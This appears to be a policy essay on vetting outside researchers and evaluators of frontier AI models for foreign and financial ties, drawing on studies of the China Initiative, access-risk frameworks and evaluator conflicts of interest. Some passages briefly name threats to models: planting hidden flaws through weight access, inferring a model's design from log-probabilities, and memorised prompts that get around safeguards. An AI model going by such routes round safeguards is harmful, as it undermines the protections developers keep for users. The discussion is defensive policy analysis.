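Even if Coxon is right about the spies, his 90% is the chance that there is at least one, and the chance that any particular colleague is a spy could be far lower. If a company had 5,000 employees, each with an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of being a spy, the chance that it employed at least one would be 1 − (1,999/2,000)^5,000, or about 92%. Its managers would still have almost no reason to suspect any one person.

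### Why most of the people a screen flags would be innocent

A screen for outside researchers has the same problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers apply for deep access and two of them would leak something if given access. The company's screen flags 80% of those who would leak and 5% of everyone else, perhaps because they have foreign funding or a second post.

On average, the screen flags 1.6 of the two leakers (0.80 × 2) and 49.9 of the 998 others (0.05 × 998). About 3 in 100 flagged people would therefore leak (1.6 of 51.5), while the other 97 neither have done nor would do anything wrong.

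That calculation assumes that future leakers fill in the form truthfully. If they all lied about the ties that would have flagged them, and the company's checks caught a quarter of the lies, the screen would flag only 20% of leakers (0.80 × 0.25). Honest people who reported their ties would still be flagged as before.

| Assumption | Leakers flagged, of 2 | Others flagged, of 998 | Chance that a flagged person would leak |
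|---|---|---|---|
| Leakers tell the truth | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3.1% |
| Leakers lie, and checks catch a quarter of the lies | 0.4 | 49.9 | 0.8% |
| Leakers lie, and checks catch nothing | 0 | 49.9 | 0% |

In the first row, the screen is quite informative. An applicant's chance of being a leaker is 1 in 500 before screening, about 1 in 32 if flagged, and about 1 in 2,400 if not flagged.

Lying removes most of that value. If the checks caught only one lie in sixteen, the screen would flag leakers at the same 5% rate as everyone else, so a flag would not help identify them. If the checks caught fewer, a flagged person would be less likely to be a leaker than an unflagged one, because most flagged people would have told the truth.

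People may disagree about screening because they expect different numbers of leakers. Someone who shares Coxon's suspicions might expect 20 among the 1,000 applicants instead of two. If the leakers told the truth, the same screen would catch 16 of them along with 49 other applicants, so about one flagged person in four would be a leaker. Nobody knows the true number, and we can't get it from NIH's count of hidden ties.

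The answer also depends on what the company does with a flag. If it refuses everyone flagged, it turns away about 31 honest researchers for each leaker it stops, or about 125 if the leakers lie. A company might reasonably accept the lower ratio to protect the weights of its best model. The higher one would be hard to justify for a project that only observes activations through a remote interface, where a leak would do less damage and the research might reveal a dangerous capability.

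A flag can also prompt a second check. If that check were just as accurate as the first and entirely independent of it, it would leave about 1.3 leakers and 2.5 honest people flagged, so roughly a third of those flagged twice would be leakers. Real checks are seldom independent, though. For example, two officials who read about the same Chinese grant will probably have the same worry.

### Deterrence, removal and pressure on honest people

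Defenders of disclosure can fairly reply that a rule may reduce the number of leakers, which the arithmetic holds fixed at two. If one of them does not apply because she would have to sign a false statement, or turns down the secret contract that would have led her to leak, the rule has halved the number of leakers without flagging anyone.

A deterrent effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because a person who turns down a contract leaves no record. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, and that did not stop Ding, so the extra penalty for lying on a company's form probably wouldn't have either. Disclosure rules are more likely to deter a professor who is about to sign a consulting agreement without thinking much about its reporting clause. An annual question about such clauses might be enough to make her read it.

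Disclosure also gives a company grounds to act before it can prove a leak. If Ding had signed a form that omitted his Chinese company, and Google had then learned of the company in the spring of 2023, Google could have cut off his access without showing that he had copied anything. Employers can often do this anyway when they discover a secret second job, so the form matters more for an outside researcher, who owes the developer only what she has agreed to.

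Removing someone on that ground requires discovering the lie and asking more than once. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, told Mint that the traditional approach of verifying someone's identity and then trusting what they do afterward can miss threats that develop over time. He has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's timeline supports it.

The third part of the reply is about people who don't want to leak. OpenAI's training sessions include a story about a spy who befriends an employee at a playground, bringing a child each time and asking about work. An honest researcher could meet someone like that, get a job offer that comes with odd questions, or learn that officials in her home country have visited her parents. If she has somewhere to report it, the company can help her or temporarily limit her access, and it may learn that someone is targeting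 its other researchers too.

The federal forms were designed to cover posts, money and contracts, so an approach that a researcher turned down would not appear on them. A developer would have to ask about approaches separately, and she would have to believe that she would not lose the project by answering honestly. Otherwise she has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer will find out about the pressure only if she gives in.

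## The effect on collaboration, careers and who applies

Disclosure rules can also deter honest researchers, who may drop a foreign colleague or not apply for funding. Several teams have tried to measure these losses since 2018, when NIH began asking universities about undisclosed foreign ties and the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. They found mostly modest losses, but none can tell how much the disclosure forms contributed.

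### What Chinese-origin faculty reported

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities, nearly all of them professors. They answered between December 2021 and March 2022, around the time the China Initiative ended.

- 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States.
- 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 42% were afraid to conduct research.
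- 61% had thought about leaving the country.
- Among those who had ever held a federal grant, 45% had considered not applying for more.

The first figure combines the 51% who felt unsafe with another 21% who were unsure, so "about half" would be a fairer summary. Respondents chose anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe almost as often as they chose government investigations.

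The survey's response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people received the invitation. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, asked its members and eleven professional associations to pass it on. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt affected were more likely to answer, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose. Both problems would make the survey overstate the harm.

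Two surveys from 2021 had similar results. At five universities, 59% of 295 Asian and Chinese faculty members did not feel safe, with a response rate of 32%. In a national survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organization, about half of 1,060 scientists with Chinese surnames feared US government surveillance, but only 6.8% of the people invited replied. The agreement among the three surveys makes their results somewhat more credible, although worried people may have been more likely to respond to each one.

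Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability if they made mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Prosecutors were charging professors over omissions on forms at the time, so these answers can't distinguish fear of the forms themselves from fear of prosecution.

In the previous two years, 42% of respondents had received disclosure inquiries from their universities. These respondents were no more likely than others to want to leave or avoid grants, but the calculation also adjusts for how fearful people were. Routine inquiries could therefore still do harm. If an inquiry frightens a professor and her fear keeps her from applying, the calculation would attribute the whole effect to fear.

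### Fewer citations in both countries

People do not always do what they say in surveys, so other researchers have used publication records. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group after an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group over the same period. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

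*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of life scientists in the United States. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries.

Their raw averages show how the method works. In the first group, citations to a year's papers fell from 383.8 per scientist before 2019 to 147.4 afterward, mainly because newer papers had less time to collect citations. In the second group, they fell from 114.0 to 47.9. If the first group's citations had fallen in the same proportion, they would have been about 161.3, so the shortfall is about 9%. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimate the shortfall at 10.5%.

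The effect on the number of papers was much smaller, a drop of 2.1% in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Other researchers cited the work less, but Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the work got worse or whether other scientists became less willing to cite it. Before the investigations, scientists with Chinese co-authors published about twice as many papers a year as the comparison group, but the two groups had followed similar trends, and reweighting them to look alike hardly changed the result.

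Scientists at most institutions were affected, and those at universities with publicly reported investigations fared no worse than others, as one would expect if scientists were reacting to news about other people's cases. Asian scientists lost about as much overall as everyone else, but more on work funded by NIH or China.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed twelve scientists, most of whom had worked with China or planned to. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years because of the investigations, and one of them had almost entirely shut down the lab. Others could legally have continued with their Chinese partners but considered it risky, because any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They also spent time asking university officials about rules that kept changing. Some felt they had to choose between federal money and their partners in China. Twelve interviews are too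 few to establish how common this was, but they show that disclosure rules can lead scientists to end collaborations the rules allow.

Chinese scientists' work also suffered. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers in China who often worked with Americans but never Europeans to those who often worked with Europeans but never Americans. After 2018, citations for the group that worked with Americans fell by 6% and its papers in the most-cited journals fell by about 9%, while its total number of papers barely changed. The most productive researchers lost the most, and on average researchers did not replace their American co-authors with equally strong ones.

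The effect was weaker on Chinese scientists who mainly relied on reading American research. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found no significant drop in their output through 2019. The two results are compatible because scientists who lose a co-author also lose access to that person's skills and equipment, but they can still read published papers.

### Less federal money, and changes of topic

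*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists and engineers, each with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors from 2009 to 2013, to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. From 2019 to 2023, the first group received 17.5% less federal research money a year than it would have if its funding had followed the second group's trend.

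The size of that drop is uncertain. Li and colleagues measured funding on a logarithmic scale and included years in which a scientist had no grant, so the percentage depends heavily on how many scientists had no grant. Funding from all sources fell by an estimated 10.8%, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The grant records don't show whether these scientists applied less often or whether agencies rejected them more often. Xie and colleagues cite a 28% fall in applications to the National Science Foundation from Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% overall. Most of that decade came before the China Initiative, so the initiative cannot explain the whole difference.

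By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with earlier Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Li and colleagues counted people as having stopped if they published nothing for three years in a row. Some of them may have retired or taken jobs at companies that don't publish. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the group with Chinese co-authors, but 64% of those who stopped.

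Other scientists changed topic. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals a scientist cited in new papers with those she had cited before, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). The average rose from 0.507 to 0.527 among scientists with Chinese co-authors and from 0.505 to 0.518 among the rest, so the extra shift in the first group was real but tiny, at 0.007.

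Scientists who changed topics more kept pace with the comparison group in federal funding, while those who stayed with their old topics fell behind. Senior scientists and those in less sensitive fields benefited, but Asian and junior scientists got no clear protection. In fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who moved further from their old topics lost even more funding.

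This is not good evidence that scientists should switch topics, because they chose whether to do so, and those who did may already have had better prospects. A Chinese government science foundation funded the study, as disclosed in the paper. That is a reason to check the analysis carefully, but it does not make the figures wrong.

### Students who went elsewhere and scientists who left

Flynn and colleagues studied the résumés of 129,223 doctoral students in science and engineering on ORCID, an online register for researchers, and compared students with Chinese names to everyone else. From 2016 to 2019, students with Chinese names became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American program, a drop of about 15% relative to the 24% of all students in the sample who went to the United States. The drop was 5.7 points among those whose earlier degree came from a top-ranked university.

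Many seem to have gone to other English-speaking countries instead. Graduates with Chinese names from American universities also became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. The figures may not hold for all students, because ORCID users tend to publish more than other researchers. But American labs would particularly want these researchers.

Among researchers already in the United States, those with Chinese names became 8 to 11% less productive than similar colleagues and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

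There is weaker evidence that established scientists left for China because of the investigations. Xie and colleagues searched a database of papers for people with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the United States and later published only from China. Across all fields, their figures add up to 490 departures in 2012, 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021.

Departures grew by 46%, 49% and 40% in three successive three-year periods. The last increase was the largest in absolute numbers, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the trend accelerated after 2018 in most fields. In percentage terms, however, it was the smallest of the three. Better pay, laboratories and status in China had been drawing scientists back for years. Those who left were a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the United States.

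### What else happened at the same time

The pandemic, the most obvious rival explanation, cannot account for all of these effects. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, and the decline Jia and colleagues found had begun by then. Leaving out papers about COVID-19 also did not change Jia and colleagues' result. The pandemic does make the sizes of the later effects less certain, because China's travel restrictions could have hurt researchers with Chinese partners more than those with partners elsewhere.

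Visas probably mattered too. In 2018, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in some sensitive fields. Several scientists told Jia and colleagues that they used Chinese collaborations to recruit students and postdocs. Flynn and colleagues cite research that found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students during this period, so refusals are unlikely to explain the fall in enrollment, but students could still have stayed away because they expected trouble.

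China also changed its own policies. It had recruited scientists from abroad for years, and in March 2020 it stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals. This could have reduced joint papers with Americans even without American pressure. That possibility is less of a problem for Aghion and colleagues because both groups they compared worked in China under the same rules. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in the proportion of Chinese students choosing doctoral programs in China, which counts against the idea that better Chinese universities drew them away from American ones.

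The effect of political conflict is the hardest to separate from the effect of the rules. Flynn and colleagues date the decline from 2016, two years before the NIH letters and the China Initiative. The decline extended to people with Chinese names but no professional ties to China, and Chinese applications and enrollment fell more in Republican-leaning states. They attribute the decline more to a sense of hostility than to any particular policy. But most students who started in fall 2016 had chosen their programs by that spring, when Donald Trump was still campaigning for the nomination, so something else may have contributed at first.

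If scientists without Chinese co-authors also became cautious because of their names, that would have lowered the comparison groups' results in the studies of co-authors, and those studies would understate the harm.

Nobody has separated the effects of the disclosure forms from those of the China Initiative prosecutions. NIH's director wrote to universities on August 20, 2018, only about ten weeks before the Initiative began, so studies that count papers or grants by year can't be used to separate the effects of the two events. Aghion and colleagues state that they use "China Initiative" to mean all the restrictions on collaboration imposed that year.

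None of the four teams that studied scientists in the United States has data from after May 2024, when the National Science Foundation began requiring the common disclosure forms. Their findings therefore come from a time when instructions were vaguer and more academics were prosecuted. Researchers might find the clearer forms less frightening but the yearly certifications more so.

NIH did not switch to the common forms until January 2026, and this accidentally created a chance to find out, because researchers could compare scientists who depend on one agency with those who depend on the other. They would have to allow for the Trump administration's grant cancellations, which affected agencies differently. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) also found that the share of young scientists in general who expected to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points,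 so a wish to leave is now weaker evidence about research security than it was in 2021.

### Lost collaboration as the purpose

Some supporters of stricter rules would not count all of these losses as harm. In their view, the rules are meant to end partnerships that give Chinese laboratories military or commercial knowledge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) accepts that reducing China's access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider impact, though it wants policymakers to understand that impact.

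On this view, Aghion and colleagues' results look partly like success. They estimate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in the most-cited journals in 2021 and would have published about 72,000 without the restrictions. This is a rough calculation that assumes the restrictions caused the whole decline in papers with American co-authors. They conclude that China's upward trend continued. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article from the Australian security think tank ASPI, China's share of world research output has risen from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%.

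That growth means the United States would lose more by isolating itself. *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors diplomacy and military restraint, argues that cutting ties could deprive Americans of access to leading research and of a way to judge what China can do. The second loss is also a security concern, because a government that knows less about Chinese laboratories is more likely to misjudge them.

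Supporters could also accept losses on both sides if China lost more. Aghion and colleagues think it did, because 146,000 researchers in China worked with Americans in 2018, while 99,000 in the United States worked with Chinese colleagues. But Flynn and colleagues found lower output among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States and no significant fall in China. The two teams studied different groups over different years, so neither result settles which country lost more.

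A policy meant to protect sensitive technology should mainly affect research on that technology. Li and colleagues found larger funding losses in fields they call high-risk, which fits that aim. They defined those fields by how many scientists had stopped publishing, though the resulting list resembles official lists of sensitive technologies. Jia and colleagues found losses across most institutions and in much of the life sciences, so the effect does not look narrowly targeted.

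Judging whether the losses were worth it requires knowing how many leaks the restrictions prevented. Ganguli and MacGarvie (2026) point out in *Science Without Borders?* that there is less evidence on how openness and restriction affect national security than on the economic and health benefits of science. The security benefit could still be large, but without that evidence, people who call the policy a success are relying mostly on judgment.

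### Chinese-origin researchers in AI

AI developers have more to lose from this kind of caution than most employers or funders. Researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in the MacroPolo count, which covers authors of papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The figure is four years old, and it is based on where researchers took their first degree, not on their citizenship or current ties. The 38% would include a longtime American citizen who went to college in Beijing and exclude someone born there who went to college in Boston.

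None of the main studies looks at AI separately. The closest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues' survey, in which faculty in engineering and computer science were more afraid of conducting research than mathematicians and physical scientists were, and had about 1.6 times the odds of wanting to avoid federal grants. The paper also gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left UCLA and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. A single departure is weak evidence, particularly because China was offering AI researchers large budgets.

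Suppose 100 researchers want deep access to a company's model, and 38 of them are of Chinese origin. The company then introduces a form about foreign ties. If 45% of the 38 decided not to apply, the same share that said in the survey they might avoid federal grants, the company would lose about 17 of its 100 potential applicants before screening anyone.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because the survey likely overstates fear and a company can refuse access but cannot prosecute anyone. But most professors need grants to run their labs, while few need one particular company's model. A researcher who dislikes the form can instead study a model whose weights anyone can download. Her career may not suffer, but the developer loses someone who might have found a dangerous capability in its system.

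The company might never notice the researchers it deters, because people who don't apply don't appear in its records. It could learn more by asking researchers who started an application why they gave up. In the survey, the most common reason for avoiding grants was fear of being punished for a mistake, so applicants may care as much about how a company treats honest errors as about what it asks them to disclose.

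## A disclosure scheme for researchers seeking model access

An AI developer that wanted to screen outside researchers for foreign and financial ties would have to write most of the rules itself. The published terms of developers' access programs don't require applicants to report who else pays them, and the federal forms that do were designed for publicly funded, open research.

### Scaling the vetting to the access

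Just Security published a framework in July 2026 for vetting foreign employees of AI companies, prompted partly by the June export controls. The strictness of the vetting would depend on how much harm an employee's access could cause:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run weapons or cyber tests would also go through a review of their contacts with certain countries.
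- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The company could adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines US agencies use for security clearances, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. It would add a detailed questionnaire and keep checking after it had granted access.

The argument for this is mainly about talent. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. If companies treated all of them as suspects, some would go to foreign competitors, and China is recruiting.

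The framework would need changes for outside researchers. A professor who wants three weeks of access to a model's activations may study a different model rather than fill out a clearance-style questionnaire that an employee who spends years at a company might tolerate. The vetting would also have to cover Americans.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) study structured access, in which a company lets outsiders, including evaluators and independent researchers, work with a model through controlled channels. They rate each type of access against risks such as theft of the model, ways around its safeguards and accidental exposure. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation firms, and Google supported the project.

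The ability to change a model's internals received the highest danger rating, because someone could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. Prompting a model was rated among the least dangerous overall, but high for the risk that someone will get around the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, since some of the threats are hypothetical and companies disclose few incidents.

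For each risk, they list technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, for example, a company could keep the weights in secure hardware that prevents export, log each session, screen the evaluator's staff and require evaluators to destroy data afterward. But they don't specify what the screening should cover, so a company that followed their advice would still have to decide whether to look at foreign funding.

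Technical controls also have limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who sees a model's log-probabilities (its estimates of how likely each possible next word is) may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. They also note that secure enclaves, which let outsiders run calculations on data they cannot copy, require all parties to be online at once. Technical controls also cannot remove what a person remembers.

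### The five steps in a company's hands

The first step, disclosure, carries over most easily. Federally funded researchers already list their posts, funders and research commitments, so a company could accept the same lists and save them work. It would also have to ask about shares in AI companies and work for other developers. It should require disclosures from the graduate students who handle the data too, because the federal forms usually don't cover them.

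Confidentiality is harder to carry over. When a professor tells NSF about a contract with an AI company, NSF doesn't compete with that company. If she tells one developer that she is testing a rival's unreleased model, she may reveal the rival's secret, and her contract with the rival may forbid it. An outside reviewer, such as a law firm, could read her full answers and tell the developer only what kind of conflict she has.

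The company could adapt the federal prohibition on malign talent programs by banning contracts that require a researcher to pass on nonpublic information or conceal the arrangement. It could drop the requirement that the sponsor come from a country of concern, because a contract that requires her to report what she learns exposes the company's secrets wherever her sponsor is based. The company might still consider the country when the access includes weights, because a hostile state could do more damage with them than most companies could.

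A company is weakest at checking disclosures. It can compare them with published papers, as NSF does, but it has no subpoena power or intelligence service, and only a few forms to compare. The government's offer to help with personnel vetting might partly make up for this if it extends to outside researchers.

However, a developer can monitor researchers more closely than a funding agency such as NSF can, because they work on the developer's computers. It can record every prompt, request for activations and attempted download. If a researcher with a project on grammar repeatedly asks about pathogens, the developer can notice this without knowing anything about her ties.

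Logging creates a problem for evaluators, though. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, keeps some of its test tasks private and compares models' results on those tasks with their results on the others. A developer that logged every prompt would see the private tasks and could learn what an evaluator had found before the evaluator was ready to publish. To limit this risk, someone outside the developer's product teams could hold the logs and open them only if there is a specific security concern.

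The fourth step is the decision. A company could usefully copy the Department of Energy's practice of assessing the project before the people, but it has more at stake in the findings than the agency does. An official who funds a study of battery chemistry has little to lose if the study goes badly for a manufacturer. An AI developer may have to delay a product because of what a safety researcher finds, so it has an interest in which researchers it admits.

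The last step, sanction, changes the most. Without the criminal penalty behind the federal forms, a company has to rely on its contract. If a researcher gave a false answer, the contract could let the company end her access immediately, require her to delete her data, and inform her university. Stealing trade secrets would still be a crime.

Financial penalties are a weak deterrent here. A professor could never pay what a frontier model is worth, although her university might be able to pay a substantial part if it also signed the agreement. Civil damages also usually depend on a loss, so a company that caught a lie before any leak might win very little. Losing access is a more credible penalty. Companies could make it harsher by sharing a list of people they have removed, but then one company's mistake could end a researcher's career in the field.

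A company could reassure applicants who fear punishment for an honest mistake by stating in the contract that researchers face no penalty if they correct an error within, say, 30 days of noticing it.

### Evaluators' conflicts of interest

For people who test AI models, ties to AI companies may matter more than foreign ties. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture its first "embedded evaluator". Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group.

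Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee if it publishes a harsh report on Anthropic, though this doesn't show that it will be lenient. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Some of the signatories may want the same work, which would give them an interest too, but that wouldn't make their argument wrong.

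SecureBio's rules for its work show what evaluators can do on their own. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results and gives no developer control over its research. Developers may mark confidential business information for removal from a report, but they may not remove unfavorable findings. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

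Banning payment by results removes the most direct incentive to please a developer, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Suppose an evaluator gets $1.2 million of its $2 million annual budget from one developer. Its director knows that an unwelcome report could cost the organization 60% of its income, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes this dependence as an inherent conflict of interest, and many evaluators are small enough to be vulnerable to it.

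*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends stronger measures. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an AI company and an auditing firm would face a cooling-off period. The paper also urges a search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of its contributors work for evaluation organizations, so they know the problem well and would also benefit from more demand for audits.

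In such a small field, cooling-off periods can exclude needed experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong forum post, defends the movement of staff by comparing it to financial regulation, where officials need to understand Wall Street.

If a rival developer funds an evaluator, the likely bias is against the company being evaluated. The evaluator might exaggerate that company's faults, and might also carry its secrets back to the rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that AI companies are worried about losing secrets this way. Measures under discussion include having a company's own employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two AI companies at the same time.

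Such a bar would protect secrets, but it might make evaluators less independent. If it applied to whole firms and not just to individuals, a firm could have only one embedded client at a time and would depend on that client for all its income from embedded work.

A tie to a rival doesn't always disqualify a tester. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other temporary access to their models, with relaxed safety filters, for testing. Soon afterward, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, but both companies said this was unrelated to the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

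Shares can bias an evaluator in either direction. Suppose she holds $50,000 of stock in the developer she is testing, and her report would delay a product and lower the share price by 10%. Publishing it would cost her $5,000. If she held stock in a rival instead, she might gain. She can remove the conflict by selling the shares or letting a colleague run the test, although a former employee may have trouble selling stock in a private company.

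These ties may deserve more attention than foreign ones for two reasons. Evaluators can fairly easily stay out of foreign talent programs, but they can hardly avoid AI developers, which control the models and often the funding. A biased evaluator can also do harm without leaking anything, by reporting that a dangerous model is safe, and controls on copying and downloading don't prevent that.

Foreign ties may still be the greater concern for access to weights, because nobody can recover weights that a foreign military has copied, whereas a second evaluator can correct a biased report.

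The two kinds of ties should also be disclosed to different people. A developer has a strong reason to look for ties through which its secrets could leak, so the researcher can report those to the developer in confidence. The developer has much less reason to worry about an evaluator who is too friendly, so the researcher should publish her ties to the developer along with her results, where readers can take them into account. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute, likewise includes signaling potential conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should share.

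### An illustrative scheme

The scheme in this table is only an illustration. It is not any company's or government's policy, and its time limits are arbitrary.

| Level of access | What the researcher reports | How the company treats a tie | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observing a public model's activations | Her current posts, funders and AI shares, and any contract that affects what she may share | Accepts it | Remote interface, cap on downloads, account that expires |
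| 2. Fine-tuning, or using an unreleased model or one without safeguards | The same for everyone on the team, plus ties from the past two years and copies of the contracts | An outside reviewer sets conditions | Work stays on the company's servers, and someone checks what leaves |
| 3. Direct access to weights | The same, for the past five years | Refuses anyone with a current tie to a rival or a listed institution, and decides other cases individually | Secure hardware on the company's premises, with no means of export |

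At all three levels, a researcher whose contract requires her to pass on what she learns or to conceal the contract has to end or change it before she gets access. In other cases, the company usually attaches conditions and seldom refuses anyone, because most people any such screen flags would never have leaked anything.

### Three applicants

Three hypothetical applicants show how the scheme compares with a nationality rule like the June 2026 order and with technical limits that are the same for everyone.

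| Applicant | Illustrative scheme | Nationality rule | Technical limits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| American professor with an honorary title at a listed university, level 1 | Accepted | Accepted without questions | Probably enough |
| British evaluator whose firm gets money from a rival developer, level 2 | Accepted with conditions | Refused | Not enough |
| Chinese doctoral student who left a listed university 18 months ago, level 2 | Accepted if he has no remaining obligations | Refused | Probably enough for files, but not for memory |

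The professor is a US citizen who wants to observe activations. She holds an unpaid title at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is on the Pentagon's list. She reports the title and confirms that it doesn't oblige her to share her research, and the company accepts her.

At this level, her disclosure adds little because she can't download the weights, the cap limits how much data she can take, and the model is already public. The company might reasonably decide that a form isn't worth the risk of putting her off. If she later asked for the weights, she would have to give up the title first, whereas a nationality rule would let her get them without anyone asking about Shanghai.

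The British evaluator wants to test whether an unreleased model, without its safeguards, can help with biological weapons. His firm gets 40% of its income from a rival developer. The outside reviewer reads the firm's contract with the rival and finds no duty to share results, but the evaluator could still pass on a technique in conversation. The reviewer therefore sets three conditions. The people who run the test may not work for the rival during the project or for six months afterward. The firm has to publish the source of its funding with the results. A second evaluator, who takes no money from the rival, has to repeat the most damaging tests.

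Technical limits can stop him from copying thousands of answers, but he could still memorize a short prompt that gets around the safeguards. The limits also don't prevent a bias in favor of the rival. Disclosure is most useful in his case because the company cannot judge his findings properly without knowing who pays him.

A nationality rule would exclude him because he is British, which is unrelated to his conflict of interest. It would also exclude an equally qualified British colleague with no tie to any developer, but admit an American whose firm gets the same 40% from the same rival.

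The student is a Chinese citizen who completed a master's degree at Fudan University, also on the list, and moved to an American university 18 months ago. His supervisor's team wants to fine-tune a model. Federal rules probably wouldn't cover his tie to Fudan, but the scheme requires him to report it because he left within the past two years.

The reviewer asks what obligations the researcher still has to anyone abroad. He may have a scholarship that requires him to return and work for his sponsor, or a former adviser who expects to see his results. If he has neither, he joins the project on the same terms as everyone else. If he has a duty to report results, he works on parts of the project that don't require deep access until he can end that duty.

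If he had applied six months later, he would not have had to report Fudan, even though he and his friendships would have been the same. Any cutoff has this flaw. A longer reporting period would include more ties that no longer matter, and a shorter one might encourage people to delay applying until they no longer had to report a tie.

Under the June order, the company would have had to refuse him, but it could have admitted an American classmate with the same Fudan degree. The order's defenders could point to possible pressure on his parents in China, a risk the scheme has no good way to measure. The technical limits would reduce the damage if he gave in to that pressure.

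### When vetting keeps critics out

Suppose the American professor has also written that the company exaggerates the safety of its models. The company could refuse her application and cite her title in Shanghai. It would be very hard for her to show that this was a pretext, because many people would accept a tie to a listed university as a good reason. The more ties a company considers, the more such reasons it will have.

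Evaluators already depend heavily on AI developers' goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the two sides, which have no uniform rules. Developers choose their evaluators, and Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Under these terms, a new firm would have less freedom to criticize Anthropic than an established partner. OpenAI said it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

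Security rules can also raise suspicions that outsiders cannot resolve. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If an outside researcher lost her access after publishing a critical paper, the public would be equally unable to tell whether security was the real reason.

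Developers can fairly answer that they have no general duty to reveal their secrets to everyone who asks, and that a critic may be careless or work for a rival. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, add independence and supplement expertise "in appropriate contexts", though developers largely decide which contexts are appropriate.

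A few rules would make abuse harder. A company could publish its criteria, as RUSI recommends for "trusted" status, and tell each rejected applicant in writing which tie was the problem, so that she can end or dispute it. Someone outside the company could hear appeals. The company could also publish how many people it refuses each year and why, and apply the same standard to its partners as to its critics. A developer that accepts an evaluator with which it runs a joint business would struggle to justify refusing a critic over a small grant from a rival.

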